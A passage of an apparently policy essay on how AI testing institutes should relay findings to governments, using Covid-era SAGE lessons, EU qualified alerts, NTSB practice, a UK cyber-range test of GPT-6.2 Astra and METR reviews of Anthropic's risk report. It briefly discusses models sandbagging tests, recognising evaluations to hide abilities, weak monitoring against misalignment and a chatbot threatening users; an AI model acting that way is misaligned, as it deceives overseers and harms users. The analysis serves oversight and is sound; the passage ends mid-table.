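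Regular briefings suit findings that build up gradually. The institute's staff might meet the counterpart body every two weeks to describe what has changed and take questions, so that officials don't first hear of a new capability during an emergency.

SAGE's secretariat circulated minutes, Vallance and Whitty briefed the prime minister in person, and officials from departments observed meetings. The minutes gave a single agreed view, as a 2010 review of the swine flu response had recommended. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in the modelling group, objected that this left out minority opinions and gave policymakers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice, saying that a prime minister who heard conflicting opinions would ask which expert to believe and end up relying on one person.

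Hallett mostly agreed with Van-Tam, and noted that reaching consensus added at most about two days. But she wanted future minutes to state the group's confidence and explain the causes of any uncertainty, which SAGE had done only occasionally. AI testers should probably go a little further and record a dissenting view whenever it would change the decision. A minister needs to know, for example, if two of ten testers think a model deliberately underperformed in a test.

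The people receiving the briefings also had trouble. Vallance wrote in his diary that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". Ministers also confused forecasts, which estimate what will happen, with scenarios, which describe what would happen under certain assumptions, such as no new restrictions. In October 2020 the government used worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. The press and some politicians attacked the modellers when events turned out differently.

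Officials could misread AI evaluations in the same way. A test with the safeguards switched off is a scenario, and a minister who presents it as a forecast will look foolish if no attack follows. Hallett recommended a short training module on scientific concepts for decision-makers, which seems worth an hour or two of their time.

The scientists received almost no feedback on their advice. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural science group, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Whitty and Vallance had deliberately kept government discussions from SAGE to protect it from political influence, but this also kept its members from learning which of their work had been useful. A counterpart body could avoid this by sending the institute a short note after each decision, explaining what the institute's finding had changed and why.

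### Secondments and the missing economists

Secondments can help with such misunderstandings. An institute lends a researcher to the counterpart body for perhaps six months. She reads draft policies, notices when someone has misread a result, and returns knowing what officials need. In 2021 two pandemic modellers joined the Covid-19 Taskforce on part-time secondments.

However, a secondee can pass on only what their home organisation knows. Stuart Glassborow, a Treasury official, was working in the prime minister's office when the pandemic began, and his job included commissioning economic data and advice from the Treasury. The government relied mainly on the Treasury for such advice, but the Treasury had no ready-made model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. It produced no estimate of the jobs or economic activity that would be lost with a lockdown or without one.

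In September 2020, when ministers were considering a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, a briefing paper advised the chancellor to "push back strongly". The paper described the lockdown's economic effects as "catastrophic" but didn't analyse those of letting infections rise. In October Johnson was still asking for "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, argued that there were too many unknowns for reliable predictions, especially about how people would behave. That is a fair point, though Hallett noted that the Treasury hadn't consulted SAGE's behavioural scientists. In June 2020 officials discussed setting up an economic version of SAGE, but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had the expertise. Hallett called that confidence misplaced. The government also published much of its scientific advice but not its economic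 advice, so the public could easily believe that scientists alone were driving the decisions.

The same imbalance could arise over AI. An institute would supply detailed evidence of a danger, while the business department would estimate what a rule would cost, and nobody outside the department would check its figures. The counterpart body should bring in outside economists before a crisis, ask them to estimate the costs of inaction as well as action, and publish their work alongside the institute's.

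### One person in two posts

Britain has also linked research and policy more directly, by giving the same person a job in each. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. She stepped back from these full-time roles for personal reasons and became security adviser to the AI Taskforce and vice-chair of the institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She was also to take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

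With this arrangement, Leung can hear about a result from the testers, judge how reliable it is and explain it to the Taskforce the same day. But both sides may come to depend too heavily on her. Officials may assume from her silence that the institute has no concerns, while the institute's staff assume she has passed something on. A minister may also struggle to tell whether she is reporting a finding or giving her own opinion about what to do.

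Northern Ireland had a more extreme version of this problem in the pandemic. Its chief medical officer, Michael McBride, was also responsible for public health policy within the health department. He told the inquiry that he seemed to be trying to wear "two hats". Hallett found it difficult to see how he could advise the rest of the government without reflecting his department's interests, and recommended that the post lose its managerial duties. The problem is milder for Leung now because both of her posts appear to be advisory. Her earlier position was closer to McBride's. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited her with both building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, which are areas meant to attract data centres.

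A channel that relies on one or two people can also fail. Ian Young, the Northern Irish health department's chief scientific adviser, was ill from 12 February to 23 March 2020. The region's scientific advisory group had to wait for his return and didn't start until 27 April. Leung's double role is useful as an extra channel, but the institute's director should still send every serious finding to the Taskforce in writing, with a copy to the minister.

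### Published warnings

If an institute warns the government privately and gets no answer, it can publish the warning. Journalists and legislators can then ask ministers what they intend to do. This works only if the institute can publish promptly, and it may need someone else's permission to publish.

In the first months of the pandemic, ministers kept SAGE's minutes and membership secret while assuring the public that they were "following the science". They used some version of this phrase at 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Vallance later called it a poor choice of words because it blurred the line between advice and policy. The phrase also let ministers shift responsibility onto scientists whose reasoning outsiders couldn't check. A former chief scientific adviser, David King, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, to give advice in public. Vallance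 pushed for publication, and the government released the minutes on 29 May.

Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice in a national emergency, with exceptions for reasons such as national security. In its reply, the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), the government supported transparency but left it to "the government of the day" to weigh the risks of sharing technical advice. There is a reasonable case for some discretion in AI, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals repeat it. An institute can usually avoid this risk by publishing its conclusion and withholding the method.

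A bigger weakness is that ministers can delay responding until press coverage fades. For example, no British law set a deadline for the government to answer the institute's letter of November 2026. The European Union has tried to solve this problem for AI, and the United States has tried to solve it for transport.

### The European Union's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. The panel needs reason to suspect one of two things, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains:

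- A general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
- A model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". These cover models with high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, and models that the Commission judges to be equivalent.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can draft an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel, currently 31 of its 60 members, must approve it. They must give the facts and their reasons, and they send the alert through a secure system. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to take measures or close the alert. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before taking any measures.

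After an alert, the Commission can use its existing powers over developers, from demanding documents to ordering them to reduce a risk. It can also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which would require the developer to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and meet cyber security requirements.

Two weeks is a short deadline for a government body, but the Office can extend it by asking the panel for more information, because the two weeks then start only when that information arrives. The Office must give reasons when it refuses to obtain company documents for the panel, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. This omission seems strange, because refusing to act on a warning matters more than refusing to request a document.

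The panel may also struggle to gather evidence. To request company documents, an appointed rapporteur needs the support of a third of the members, currently 20, and the Office can still refuse. The Commission pays experts only for tasks that the Office has requested, so a member who spends a month preparing an unwelcome alert on her own initiative is not paid for it. She then has to persuade 30 colleagues to form a majority. The majority rule protects companies from one eccentric expert and gives an alert more weight. But a smaller group, perhaps ten members, should at least be able to demand a written answer from the Office.

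No alert seems to have become public by early December 2026. The panel may still have issued one, since the regulation doesn't list alerts by name among the documents that must appear on the Commission's website. The panel is also very new. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

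The European Commission had intended to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its full powers over model developers began in August 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But it appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months nobody could issue an alert. The Commission can also act without one. In November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

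### The duty to respond in American transport

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has far more experience of giving warnings it can't enforce. It investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends changes. Since 1967 it has issued more than 15,800 recommendations. It can't make a rule or ground an aircraft, but federal law requires the recipient of a recommendation to respond, often by a deadline and in public.

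The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to a safety recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt it in full, adopt part of it or refuse. PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation's Responses to Safety Recommendations* explains that the secretary must give a timetable for whatever the department adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The secretary also reports to Congress, and the NTSB sends its comments on that report to two congressional committees within another 90 days, according to FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*.

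In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation updated its internal rules for handling safety recommendations for the first time since 1994. *U.S. Department of Transportation Procedures for Handling National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2026) gives the department's agencies 30 days to answer a recommendation that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) marks as urgent. Each agency, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, must appoint a liaison officer and meet the NTSB at least quarterly. It must also tell the department's policy office about any serious disagreement, including one over the cost of a new rule. This last requirement would be especially useful for AI because it stops a dispute between two middle-ranking officials from going unnoticed.

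The acceptance rate for NTSB recommendations looks high, at 80.5 per cent in 1988 and 82.2 per cent in 2008, according to the agency's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). The yearly figures move so little that they are probably cumulative, which would hide a bad year. In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, according to its *Safety Recommendations*, so 88 per cent of those closed were acceptable. But this leaves out every recommendation that was still open, and the NTSB says that closing one usually takes several years.

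Other counts are less favourable. Journalists found that the NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA over 25 years as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after another crash (InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*). The railway regulator had acted on 5 of 81 safety recommendations, according to a journalism centre's count in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

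The response to one disaster shows how much urgency matters. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. In early 2026 the NTSB issued 50 more. Six months later its chair was still pressing for action on the open ones, insisting that all 50 were necessary (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

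It is hard to say how much of the 82 per cent is due to the legal duty. Manufacturers, which the statute doesn't cover, also receive recommendations and often comply. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in 2022, for instance, De Havilland Canada rewrote its maintenance manual as the NTSB had asked. The NTSB's reputation and the memory of the victims are probably much of the reason recipients comply. An AI institute will often warn about a disaster that hasn't happened, so it should expect a lower rate even with the same law.

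An AI institute would also have to write something that officials can accept or refuse. A minister can acknowledge a bare test score without deciding anything. The NTSB avoids this by telling a named organisation what to change. An AI institute that did the same would be moving into policy, but it could stop one step earlier and name the decision that its finding calls into question, such as whether hospitals should keep using a certain product. The counterpart body would then have to answer in public within 30 days, or within a week in urgent cases. Ninety days is too long because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

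### Dependence on voluntary access

All these channels are useful only if the institute has something to report. In Britain, that depends on voluntary access, meaning that companies let the institute test their models without being legally required to.

In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The institute had not caused the interruption and had no legal means of ending it.

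Dependence on companies could also affect what the institute publishes. Suppose its testers find that a model's safeguards fail easily, and the developer's next model is due in a month. Without lying, they might wait for a repair before publishing, which is often responsible, and then describe the failure as one the company has fixed. They might also leave out the model's name, or spend the next quarter on a subject the company prefers. The staff also know the companies well. According to the AI Security Institute, a research director came from Google DeepMind, and Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding for these reasons, but it would be very hard for outsiders to detect.

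Opponents usually reply that compulsion could do more harm than good. A company under a legal order can hand over only what the law demands, as late as the law allows, and through its lawyers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that cooperative companies have given the institute a privileged view of how they develop their models, and that its tests before release have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. A British law might also lead an American company to release its models later in Britain, and it wouldn't bind the White House.

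This is a good argument against turning the institute into an inspectorate, but a weaker one against any compulsory power. A regulator could have the power to demand access only after a company had refused the institute, and most companies would never encounter it. The EU should eventually provide some evidence, because the Commission can now demand access to frontier models, though its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If companies become noticeably less open with the EU than with Britain, the case for voluntary access will look stronger.

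Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test and verify AI systems, and to do more research on subjects such as tracing the actions of AI agents. The research would be useful whether or not companies grant early access. Supporting the industry would create a new conflict of interest, because an institute trying to help British testing firms grow will find it awkward to report that their tests don't work.

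### Safeguards for independence

Three safeguards could protect an institute from ministers and companies: a right to publish, a separate budget and outside reviewers.

A right to publish is the most useful protection against ministers. The pandemic showed how weak custom is, since the established practice was to release SAGE's minutes only after a crisis had ended. An institute needs a written rule that it will publish within, say, 60 days unless somebody outside the responsible department accepts a specific reason for delay. The rule can't stop staff from censoring themselves to please a company, but they could make self-censorship harder by recording in every report how long they had the model, which version they tested, and whether the developer read a draft or asked for changes. They could also list each year the requests for access that companies had refused.

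The institute says its budget comes with long-term resourcing commitments. These make it harder for a minister to punish an unwelcome report with a sudden cut, but a government can still weaken a scientific body through gradual cuts. Public Health England had a budget of £287 million when the pandemic arrived, and Vallance told the inquiry that years of cuts to its science funding must have limited what it could do. A fixed five-year budget, voted on directly by the legislature, would be stronger protection than a minister's promise. A separate budget gives little protection against companies, though, because money can't replace access to an unreleased model.

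Outside reviewers can catch both kinds of pressure if they are independent and can see the evidence. Under the EU panel's fairly strict conflict-of-interest rules, members can't work for a model developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. An institute that applied the same rules to its reviewers would exclude some of the people who know most about frontier models, but it could still take written evidence from them.

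Choosing reviewers from a small circle is another danger. Leon Danon, one of the pandemic modellers, thought the dominance of teams from two London universities had made the modelling group's advice less robust. But recruiting more widely costs money. Most SAGE participants were unpaid, and some received threats. Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish government, told the inquiry she didn't know whether she would serve on such a group again. An AI institute should pay its reviewers, help them with personal security and let them rerun a sample of its tests. If a company refuses to let them see the model, the institute should say so on the first page.

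## Deciding what a finding justifies

Outside reviewers can confirm that an institute ran a test properly, but an official still has to turn the result into a claim about the world, such as "hospitals are in more danger than they were in the spring", before anyone can decide what to do. The official should ask what the testers measured, under what conditions, how far the result applies to real use, who could repeat the test, and what information has been withheld. Officials who skip one of these questions usually claim too much, though they can also claim too little.

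A result that the AI Security Institute published in December 2026 is good to practise on because it is alarming and easy to misquote, and because the institute was frank about the result's limits.

### What the institute measured

The institute tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to get through on its own. Zero Energy, its hardest so far, imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders had left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but in Zero Energy a model had to find a weakness that nobody had planted.

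On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its attempts, without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost about $168 in model usage, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's headline used the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both sets of figures are accurate, but an official who puts $50 in a minister's briefing is reporting the best of twelve runs. Neither cost includes what an attacker would spend on people and preparation.

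Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network. A model that succeeded less than 78 per cent of the time would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But all twelve attempts were on one network. If the builders made an unusual mistake in Zero Energy, the model could have benefited from it every time, and a thirteenth run would not reveal that. Officials would learn more from testing the model on a second network than from another hundred runs on the first.

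The comparison between models is more reliable than the perfect score, because any oddities in the network were also there for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July. The institute accepted that the older model might have succeeded with more time, computing power or different instructions. Even so, an official can be fairly confident that hacking ability rose a lot in a few months, but rather less confident about the level it has reached.

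### Conditions and real use

The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make it refuse to help with hacking. The institute stated in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results therefore do not show how the models perform in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out several other conditions:

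- Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching the network or responding to intruders.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold inside.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems and no real users.
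- The models had no internet access.

The official should work out which way each condition pushes the result. A security team might have noticed and stopped the intrusion, and the extra access saved the models some work, so these two conditions probably make real companies look more exposed than they are. The size of the network could push the result either way, because a small network has fewer weaknesses but also less to search through. Internet access might have helped the models.

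The institute described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than this test showed. That is reasonable as a claim about ability, but it doesn't establish a minimum level of danger to the public, because safeguards and defenders affect the danger without changing what the models can do.

How much the missing safeguards matter depends on how well they work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, on the older of the two Astra models. It told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the tested version and extra checks on anyone who wanted broader access.

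The official also needs to know which decision the result is for. The safeguards are central to deciding whether OpenAI should keep selling the model, so the institute would have to repeat the test with them switched on. They matter less to deciding how hospitals should protect themselves over the next two years, because criminals might steal a model or find another developer's model with weaker protection. For that decision, the test's lack of a security team is the more serious gap, since a hospital can hire one.

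The institute also concluded that its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical", the top level for cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Under the framework, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion. The rating is a company's label for what a model can do, but a minister who hears the word "critical" may take it for the government's assessment of the threat.

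### Who could repeat the test

Very few people could repeat this test, because the institute owns the network and testing the model without its safeguards requires OpenAI's cooperation. The institute intends to test other developers' models on Zero Energy, but for now officials can't tell whether OpenAI is ahead of its rivals or its model was just tested first.

The closest thing to a second opinion is *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI and used different tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, which supports the claim of a sharp rise. But GPT-6 Astra failed the other 140 challenges, so nobody should generalise from its perfect score on one network. Both evaluators relied on OpenAI for access, so neither is fully independent of the company, though they appear to be independent of each other.

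After asking these questions, the official can write that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and a foothold inside, can take over a small, well-protected company network that nobody is watching, for a median cost of about $168. The result does not support the claim that anyone with an OpenAI account can now break into a real company for $50.

The supported claim is less exciting, but it still justifies asking organisations to check how far an intruder could get once inside and whether anyone would notice. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. The claim would not justify ordering OpenAI to withdraw the model, because that would require evidence about the version on sale.

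### What somebody has withheld

The institute gathered the Zero Energy evidence itself. Withholding evidence is a bigger problem when a company owns it, as in a review by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the dangers from its own models. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as low. It had previously rated this risk "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

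METR's staff read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which contained examples that the company had left out of the public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

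The withheld evidence changed the reason for the rating but not the rating itself. The reason affects how long the rating will last. If good monitoring keeps the risk low, the risk might stay low when a more capable model arrives, but if it is low because today's models can't do much damage, it could rise with the next release. A counterpart body that had read only the public version might reasonably have planned to reassess the risk in a year, but after reading METR's review, it should do so before the next model.

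Reviewers have limits too, so officials should ask what a reviewer saw and who could change the review. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or cut any part of the review, but it cut nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments, and none affected their conclusions. Disclosing all this helps readers decide how much to discount the review.

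A later METR project shows how a company can mislead readers without publishing anything false. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, because Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But someone deciding whether AI research is speeding up dangerously would react differently to "less than two" and "about two, possibly more".

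In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

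In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists don't have to trust their judgement on hard questions. Otherwise, she wrote, nobody can easily tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. She accepted that trade secrets and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. Some secrecy is also in the public interest, because a company that speeds up its rivals by publishing its methods may make the danger worse.

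Unlike the public, a government can ask to see the evidence in confidence, though the company may refuse where access is voluntary. METR's November assessment is a useful model for the request. Its staff published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. With such a table, an official can ask for only the one or two missing items that might change the decision, which a company will find harder to refuse than a demand for everything. If the company still refuses, the official should treat the conclusion as the opinion of the people who saw the evidence, and tell the minister so.

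### An invented calculation

Once the claim is clear, someone has to decide whether it is strong enough to act on. A short calculation can help, mainly by showing people what they disagree about. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a counterpart body is deciding whether to impose a safety measure on a new model. Before any test, the body's staff think there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is seriously dangerous. The institute has a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones.

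Among 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous. The test would flag 40 of these, along with 95 of the 950 safe models. Of the 135 flagged models, 40 would be dangerous, so a flag raises the chance of danger from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 would be dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance to about 1 per cent.

Safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. A flagged model is therefore less likely to be dangerous than people often expect. A minister who hears that the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models may wrongly assume that a flagged model is 80 per cent likely to be dangerous.

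Suppose the measure costs £50 million and would avert £400 million of harm if the model is dangerous. Acting is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 12.5 per cent (50 divided by 400). The body should therefore act if the test flags the model, since the chance of danger is then 30 per cent, and hold off if the model passes, since the chance is then 1 per cent. Without the test, the chance would have been 5 per cent and the body would also have held off.

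Departments will dispute these inputs. The table changes one at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Disputed input | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance after a pass | Chance needed to justify acting | Act on a flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original figures) | 30% | 1.2% | 12.5% | Yes |
| Chance before the test is 1%, not 5% | 7% | 0.2% | 12.5% | No |
| Test catches 40% of dangerous models, not 80% | 17% | 3.4% | 12.5% | Yes |
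| Test wrongly flags 30% of safe models, not 10% | 12% | 1.5% | 12.5% | No, narrowly |
| Measure costs 100, not 50 | 30% | 1.2% | 25% | Yes |
| Harm averted is 150, not 400 | 30% | 1.2% | 33% | No |
| Harm averted is 5,000, not 400 | 30% | 1.2% | 1% | Yes, and on a pass |

Departments don't need to agree on how dangerous AI is to agree on what to do. If the interior ministry puts the starting chance at 20 per cent and the business ministry puts it at 3 per cent, both should act after a flag and hold off after a pass, because that is the right response for any starting chance between about 2 and 39 per cent. A department that puts the chance at 1 per cent is outside that range, so its disagreement affects the decision, and its officials should have to explain their figure.

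The decision changes at a false-flag rate of just under 30 per cent, so the body could ask the institute to estimate that rate more precisely by running the test on more models that everyone believes to be safe. The share of dangerous models that the test catches has less effect on what to do after a flag, but it affects how far anyone should trust a pass. If models can recognise a test and hide what they can do, as Anthropic considered possible, a pass is much less reassuring.

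A second test is often the best response to a close call. If another test with the same error rates also flagged the model, the chance of danger would rise to 77 per cent. If the model passed, the chance would fall to about 9 per cent, and the body should hold off. These figures hold only if the two tests err independently. Two teams using the same simulated network would share its flaws. The body also has to consider the harm that could happen while it waits for the second result.

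This kind of calculation is not much use in cases like the last row of the table. If the harm estimate is high enough, the body should act whatever the test finds, so running the test is pointless. That may occasionally be right, but more often it suggests that people should examine the estimate or look for a cheaper measure. A measure that cost 15 and averted the same harm would be worth taking at 5 per cent, before any test.

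Real evaluations rarely come with known error rates because there are too few confirmed cases of dangerous models to check them against. Nobody could fill in the table for Zero Energy with much confidence. But officials who decide without a calculation still rely on assumptions about these numbers, and their colleagues can't challenge those assumptions unless someone writes them down.

### How much evidence to wait for

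The example assumes that somebody has a test, but many AI risks don't have a good one yet, and people disagree about whether governments should regulate before they have stronger evidence. The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, a danger may arrive before they are ready for it.

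Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, trace this problem to David Collingridge's work of 1980.

In 2024 *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argued that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy" to address them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to first understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to estimates of the risk from human-level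 AI because there is no past data to calibrate them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument when he vetoed an AI safety bill that year, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

There are good reasons for this caution. Carvão and colleagues point out that poorly designed rules can suppress innovation and protect established firms from new rivals, and that detailed requirements can lock early assumptions into law. Companies may also move their work to countries with fewer rules, and a bad law may take years to repeal.

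Casado's question is useful to ask about Zero Energy. An official would want to know how long skilled human intruders would need to take over the same network, and what they would charge. Some coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months people spent building the network, but as Thesis9 pointed out, that comparison doesn't answer the question. Still, Casado complained in 2024 that discussion of marginal risk relied on "research questions and hypotheticals", and that is now much less true for hacking.

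The main reply is *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025). They value evidence, but argue that governments which demand too much of it before acting can make it harder to get. Part of their argument is that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and many of them work for the AI industry or have taken its money.

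A good record also does not rule out a new kind of disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose.

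These examples justify some suspicion, but they can't settle the question, because the warnings about tobacco and climate change turned out to be right and a list of false alarms would suggest the opposite. An author's undisclosed ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but the argument may still be sound.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning a use, and process rules, which set procedures developers must follow, such as registering large models or reporting serious incidents. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

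The dispute is narrower than it first appears. Bommasani and his co-authors also wanted a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though they did not specify regulators' role. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether governments should compel companies to provide the information.

The invented calculation gives a rough value for such information. Without the test, the body takes no action on any model. With it, the body spends 50 on each of the 13.5 per cent of models that the test flags, an average of 6.75 per model. It averts a harm of 400 in each of the 4 per cent that are dangerous and flagged, an average of 16 per model. The test is therefore worth about 9 per model, but only if the body acts on the results. In that case, a law requiring the test would be worthwhile if it cost less than 9 per model.

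Casper and colleagues treat the cost of process rules as very small, and call the cost of registration "practically negligible". This is probably right for one form that a large developer fills in once, but they list 15 such measures, and the combined burden on a smaller company could be substantial. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to take the most demanding steps, but this doesn't help a firm that has made no such promise. They are more convincing on the fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They argue that if this happens, it will be because the reported information persuaded policymakers.

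A counterpart body can therefore ask for different amounts of evidence for different decisions. It could require companies to report incidents based on a plausible concern, but it should want much stronger evidence, probably from more than one test, before it takes a model off the market. Anyone who asks for more evidence should have to say what result would change their mind, who will produce the evidence and by when. For example, if ministers decide to wait until the institute has tested Zero Energy with a security team on duty, they should set a deadline and agree in advance what they will do if the test isn't finished by then.

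## Choosing a policy instrument

The same finding can justify both weak and strong measures. After the AI Security Institute's test on Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre could immediately advise organisations to reassess their defences, but any of them could ignore the advice. Parliament could oblige them to act, perhaps a year or two later. Officials often need a weak measure that starts now and a strong one that replaces it once lawyers have finished the drafting.

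### Eight instruments

The table runs from the least legal force to the most. The times are rough, and a determined government can beat them.

| Instrument | Who can issue it | Usual time | Whom it binds | Enforcement | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
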